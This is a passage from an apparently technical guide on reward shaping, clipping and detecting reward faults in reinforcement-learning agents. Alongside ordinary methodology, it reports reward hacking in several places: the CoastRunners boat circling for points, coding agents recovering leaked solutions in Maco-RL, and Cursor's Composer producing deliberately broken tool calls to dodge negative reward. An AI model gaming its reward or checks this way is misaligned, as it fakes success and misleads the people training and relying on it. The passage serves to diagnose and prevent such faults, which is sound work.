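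The simple structure was not the best policy under the reward without the penalty. With invalid diagrams counted as 0, it earned about 0.75 on average, while the varied diagrams from the penalised model would have earned 0.76. Qwen got stuck on the simple structure, so this is one of the cases where changing the reward affects training but not which policy is better.

The result for Qwen is fairly credible because it also appeared when training started from a Qwen model that had not learned from examples, where the score for following the rules was 0.784 without the penalty and 0.875 with it. The result for Llama is weaker. Rombach and colleagues ran two mathematically identical versions of the penalised reward, written in separate code. Starting from a Llama model that had not learned from examples, one version led to 39 valid diagrams and the other to 88. With that much variation between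 runs, a single comparison could easily miss a real effect of the penalty.

### Bounded rewards and clipping

Dividing by the standard deviation already limits the size of an update, because no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses and 3.87 for sixteen. But an extreme reward still shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. Suppose that four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and -10, the last because of many accumulated penalties. Their advantages are 0.72, 0.50, 0.50 and -1.72, so the two ordinary failures get about 70% as much encouragement as the success. If the code clips the last reward to -1, the advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41, and only the success is encouraged.

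This is a good reason to cap the total penalty for an attempt, as Lu and Kankanhalli do at 0.30. Chen and colleagues use several caps. They limit the score for a request to 2, and if the negative scores for reports in one message total less than -2, the code scales them back to -2. Neither group tested its reward without the caps.

The clearest test of clipping concerns a learned reward. In the experiment with school mathematics described earlier, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the share of problems solved at the first attempt stayed between 52% and 58% for all six clipping ranges. The reward for each token came from a second model, which estimated the probability $D$ that the token belonged to good reasoning:

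$$r = \ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

Clipping this to [-1, 1] removes the differences among probabilities above 73% and among those below 27%. The code clipped each token's reward, averaged the clipped rewards over the response, and compared the averages within the group. This order helps explain why the range mattered so little. Even the range from 0 to 2, which removes all negative rewards, gave 54%, because subtracting the group's mean makes the rewards of below-average responses negative again.

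Using the learned reward to pick the best of 16 answers nearly eliminated the remaining differences, raising the scores by 11 to 17 points and bringing all six versions to between 68% and 70%. Clipping may matter more in training that lacks the other safeguards used here, which included a replay memory and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Clipping can break the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because that guarantee depends on the shaping terms cancelling exactly. Suppose a programming agent receives shaping rewards each turn, and its potential rises by 0.75 for each test its code passes, with no discounting. If it repairs two tests one at a time and then undoes both repairs in a single edit, it receives 0.75, 0.75 and -1.5, which sum to zero. Clipping each turn's reward to [-1, 1] changes the last reward to -1, so the agent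 gains 0.5 each time it repeats the cycle. Clipping the task's own reward before adding the shaping terms removes this gain, just as clipping Zork's points first preserves the size of the penalties.

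## Checking the trained agent for side effects of the reward

The programming agent that gains 0.5 each time it repairs and breaks the same two tests would show a rising reward throughout training, so its reward curve wouldn't reveal the problem. Detecting a fault in the reward requires a measurement that the changes to the reward don't affect. Finding out which change is responsible usually takes a few extra training runs.

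### Scoring by the raw score and by the outcome

The first step is to run separate evaluation episodes with every reward edit switched off and record only the raw score. It helps to plot this score next to the return from the edited rewards. If the two curves move apart, the agent is getting better at something other than the game.

Sometimes the raw score is itself a poor measure of the intended behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

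DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, which explains why the agent gained by circling. Because those points were part of the game, the raw score would have made the agent look excellent, while a count of finished races would have exposed the problem. A yes-or-no outcome, such as "finished the race" or "brought a treasure home", is therefore worth choosing before training and reporting beside the score.

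Someone should also watch or read the highest-scoring episodes. In an early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents recovered leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. A sample of successful attempts would therefore have contained about 3.5 times as many of these cases as a random sample of the same size.

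### What to record during training

Episode length is most useful together with the cause of termination, because a short episode may end in a win or a death. The training library can affect both. Castro points out that Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end an Atari episode by default when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. If there is a step cost and losing a life ends the episode, the agent avoids later step costs by losing a life. The same training setup could therefore produce an agent that plays carefully in one library and recklessly in another.

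The code should record the share of steps on which an action is refused and the number of different valid actions the agent takes per episode. If both fall together, the agent may have stopped exploring.

The share of all rewards that clipping changed can understate its effect when few steps earn points. In Yin and May's larger experiment, 99.9% of the stored transitions had no positive reward, so changing the reward for every treasure would have altered only 0.1% of the stored rewards. The share of point-earning steps whose reward clipping changed is more informative, as is the fraction of all points it removed.

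Wheeler and Lofwall, in *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, give an example in which such records reveal the fault. They trained a small controller to direct a fixed code-writing model, with actions such as running the tests or stopping. With a hand-designed shaping reward, the controller solved none of the held-out problems in any of five runs. It ran the tests more often than a controller whose reward took costs into account (31% of actions against 8%) and stopped less often (4% against 19%). Its episodes averaged 14.5 steps, compared with 5.2 for the other controller.

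When the reward has several terms, the code should log each one separately. OpenAI needed such a breakdown to explain why its language models kept mentioning goblins (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward term meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without either word. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, so checking only where the reward applied would have missed part of the effect.

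### Comparing a good episode with a bad one

An agent may behave poorly because the edited reward favours that behaviour or because it has failed to learn something better. Comparing the discounted returns of two episodes under the edited reward often shows which explanation is right, without any training. One is a good episode, perhaps from an expert or a script, and the other is a typical episode from the trained agent. If the agent's episode has the higher return, the reward is wrong. If the good episode has the higher return, the likely problem is exploration or learning.

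Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this kind of comparison to published rewards. They surveyed 19 papers and examined 10 in detail. Nine of the 10 gave enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and in 7 of those 9 the crash had the higher return.

The other two needed a finer test, which asks how often a car may crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. One of them was a reward for crossing an intersection, with a step cost of 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, a penalty of 10 for a collision and a reward of 1 for reaching the other side. Without discounting, Knox and colleagues estimate these returns:

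| Episode | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cross safely in 4 seconds | 20 | 0.8 |
| Stay parked until the 20-second limit | 100 | -1 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 | -10.1 |

If $p$ is the chance of crossing safely, driving and parking are equally good when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. A car that crashes in 16% of its attempts is therefore as good as a parked one. On a crossing of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

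The step cost accounts for part of this tolerance. Without it, the three returns would be 1, 0 and -10, and the break-even crash rate would fall to 9%. Clipping would increase the tolerance much more. If it reduced the collision penalty from 10 to 1, driving would earn a higher return than parking even for a car that crashed in about 94% of its attempts.

The exact figures depend on assumptions about distances and speeds, and nobody proposed using these simulated cars on the road. A mild penalty may also help in training, since a severe one can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves, so that training ends with the correct reward.

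### Retraining with the changes removed or rescaled

Further training runs can show which edit is responsible:

1. Train with all the edits, with none, and with each one removed in turn. For the Zork recipe, that makes five settings.
2. Use several random seeds for each setting, at least five if the budget allows, and report every run. A single run per setting can't separate the effect of an edit from chance, as Rombach and colleagues' two identical rewards showed.
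3. Multiply the final reward by 0.1 and by 10, as in Luo's experiments, to see whether its scale affects learning.
4. Late in training, lower the penalties gradually to zero and continue for a while without them.

The multiplication has to come after the last clip, or the clip will partly undo it. If the algorithm adds a fixed bonus for random choices, a second test should multiply that bonus by the same factor, to separate its effect from that of the reward scale. The multiplier cancels in a group-based algorithm that divides by the standard deviation, so rescaling only the penalties is more useful there.

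When the penalties are faded out in a DQN, the replay memory still contains rewards that include the old penalties. Storing the points and the penalties separately lets the code recompute the reward whenever it draws a transition. Removing a step cost also raises the correct Q-values, so the agent needs time to adjust before it is evaluated.

If refusals stay rare and the raw score stays steady, the penalty is no longer needed. If the raw score rises, the penalty was probably lowering the agent's performance. A habit can persist without being useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the habit.

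### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Short episodes with low scores | The step cost makes quitting the best policy, or the agent dies through lack of skill | Compare the returns of a good episode and a quick death, then retrain without the step cost |
| Full-length episodes in which nothing happens | A penalty has stopped exploration, or the rewards are too small to affect learning | Retrain without the penalty, then with all rewards multiplied by 10 |
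| High return from edited rewards, flat raw score | The agent repeats a cycle that earns a shaping reward, or it only avoids penalties | Total each reward term separately, and add up the rewards around one cycle |
| Indifference to large rewards | Clipping hides their size, heavy discounting shrinks distant ones, or the agent has never found them | Place a large and a small reward at equal distances, then retrain without clipping |

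In the last test, an agent trained on clipped rewards should choose each treasure about equally often, even after finding both many times. If the agent takes the larger treasure when both are equally distant but ignores it when it is far away, the discount factor is a more likely cause than clipping.

### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a text game has five treasures worth 5 points each, 20 steps apart, and ends when the player collects the last one. A perfect run takes 100 steps. A pit 9 steps from the start also ends the game, without a penalty. The designer applies the Zork recipe with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 200 steps, and the trained agent jumps into the pit.

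The table gives averages over five seeds. The returns are discounted and use the edited rewards of each setting.

| Edits in training | Return of a perfect run | Agent's return | Points | Steps | Refused | Different commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | -3.2 | -0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 6 |
| No step cost | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 5 |
| No refusal penalty | -3.2 | -1.0 | 0 | 10 | 15% | 11 |
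| No clipping | 8.0 | -0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 6 |
| Clipping only | 2.9 | 2.2 | 21 | 130 | 17% | 31 |

The first row shows that the reward is wrong. Each treasure earns 1 after clipping but takes 20 steps to reach, so a perfect run has a lower return than falling into the pit.

Removing the step cost corrects the ranking, but the agent still scores nothing. It now stays alive for all 200 steps and repeats five harmless commands, which suggests that the refusal penalty is the cause. Removing only that penalty doesn't help either, because the pit is again the best choice. Without clipping, a perfect run is clearly best, but the agent finds the pit long before it finds a treasure.

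The run with clipping alone shows that at least some of the edits mattered, which isn't clear from the points in the first four rows. When two edits can each ruin the score, removing only one leaves the other to ruin it, so the designer has to start from a working version and add the edits back. Here, the designer can leave out the step cost, and can restore a small refusal penalty once the agent scores regularly.

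### How people design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

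They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. The rankings at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, the correlations between algorithms ranged from -0.08 to 0.25.

Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each score averaged only ten training runs. One reward gave a total of 232,055 steps without hunger with Double DQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was smaller but still large, so a reward that works well with one algorithm can fail with another.

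Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. The participants came from four US universities and had all researched, used or studied reinforcement learning, though most were still students. Their results were poor for such a small problem:

- 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy scored worse than the true best policy for at least some positions of the food and water.
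- 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts (68%) had overfitted it. Another reward they had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.
- 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

The first result is stronger because Booth and colleagues computed the best policies directly. The second uses a lenient definition of overfitting, since a reward counts as overfit if it underperforms with just one algorithm, even one the participant never meant to use.

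The main cause of the invalid rewards was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave -1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, -0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and collect 0.3 on most steps, even though the order of the values looks sensible. When the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching it before becoming thirsty, so the trip is rarely worthwhile. People can easily make the same mistake with a step cost, because 0.1 per step looks small but adds up over an episode.

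Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward that states the true problem and another for training, which the designer may tune. By this standard, the designer can set step costs and penalties by trial and error as long as the raw score stays fixed. Anyone who then changes the algorithm or the discount factor should test the step costs and penalties again.

Software can also help people compare rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of episodes agrees with a person's. In a study of 11 people using the same grid world, participants picked rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they had the measure. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with people tuning rewards for a simulated Moon landing. With the measure, their agents succeeded more often, and they rated the work as 30%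 less demanding. Both studies were small, but the method resembles the comparison of good and bad episodes above, which anyone can do by hand.

### Broken tool calls in Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users. At first, the training code discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. AI Beat discussed this account in *The agent learns to dodge* (March 2026).

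Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns -1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns -0.4 on average, while a discarded one incurs no penalty. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The earlier advice to start with zero reward for refusals is thus safe when an ordinary failure also earns zero, but not when it earns less.

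Measuring the rate of invalid calls at each level of task difficulty would have revealed the problem, if the code counted those calls before discarding them. Comparing the reward for an invalid call with the reward for a genuine attempt that failed would have revealed it before training.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this when monitoring showed a fall in the share of responses with edits, and it changed the reward. Recording how varied an agent's actions are also helps detect such side effects. Jackson and colleagues give no figures for how common the broken calls became.

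*Maco-RL* reports a related failure from November 2026. The language model that graded the agent's work was too lenient about invalid tool calls, which helped cause the reward to collapse repeatedly on one set of tasks. The researchers made the checks stricter, shortened the attempts, and ended an attempt with zero reward as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps, but no test shows which of the three changes was needed.

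### Stating how the code departs from the formal problem

Other people can check for side effects only if they know what the code did, which is a practical reason to follow Castro's advice and state how the code departs from the formal problem. Knox and colleagues found that only 1 of the 10 papers they examined fully described the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length.

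For an agent like Yin and May's, a short table covers the main points:

| Part of the problem | What to state |
|---|---|
| State | What the agent receives, and what the game hides from it |
| Actions | The list of commands, where it came from, and any mask |
| Reward | The raw points and every edit, in the order in which the code applies them |
| Endings | What ends an episode, and whether the learning target keeps the future value at a time limit |
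| Discount factor | The value in training and the value in evaluation |

The last row is easy to overlook. Castro advises reporting the $\gamma$ used in training and the $\gamma$ used in evaluation (which is 1 for an undiscounted score), and using the same evaluation value for every algorithm compared. An agent trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ may leave a distant treasure behind because its training objective gives it little weight, and a reader who knows only the final score could mistake this for a failure to learn.
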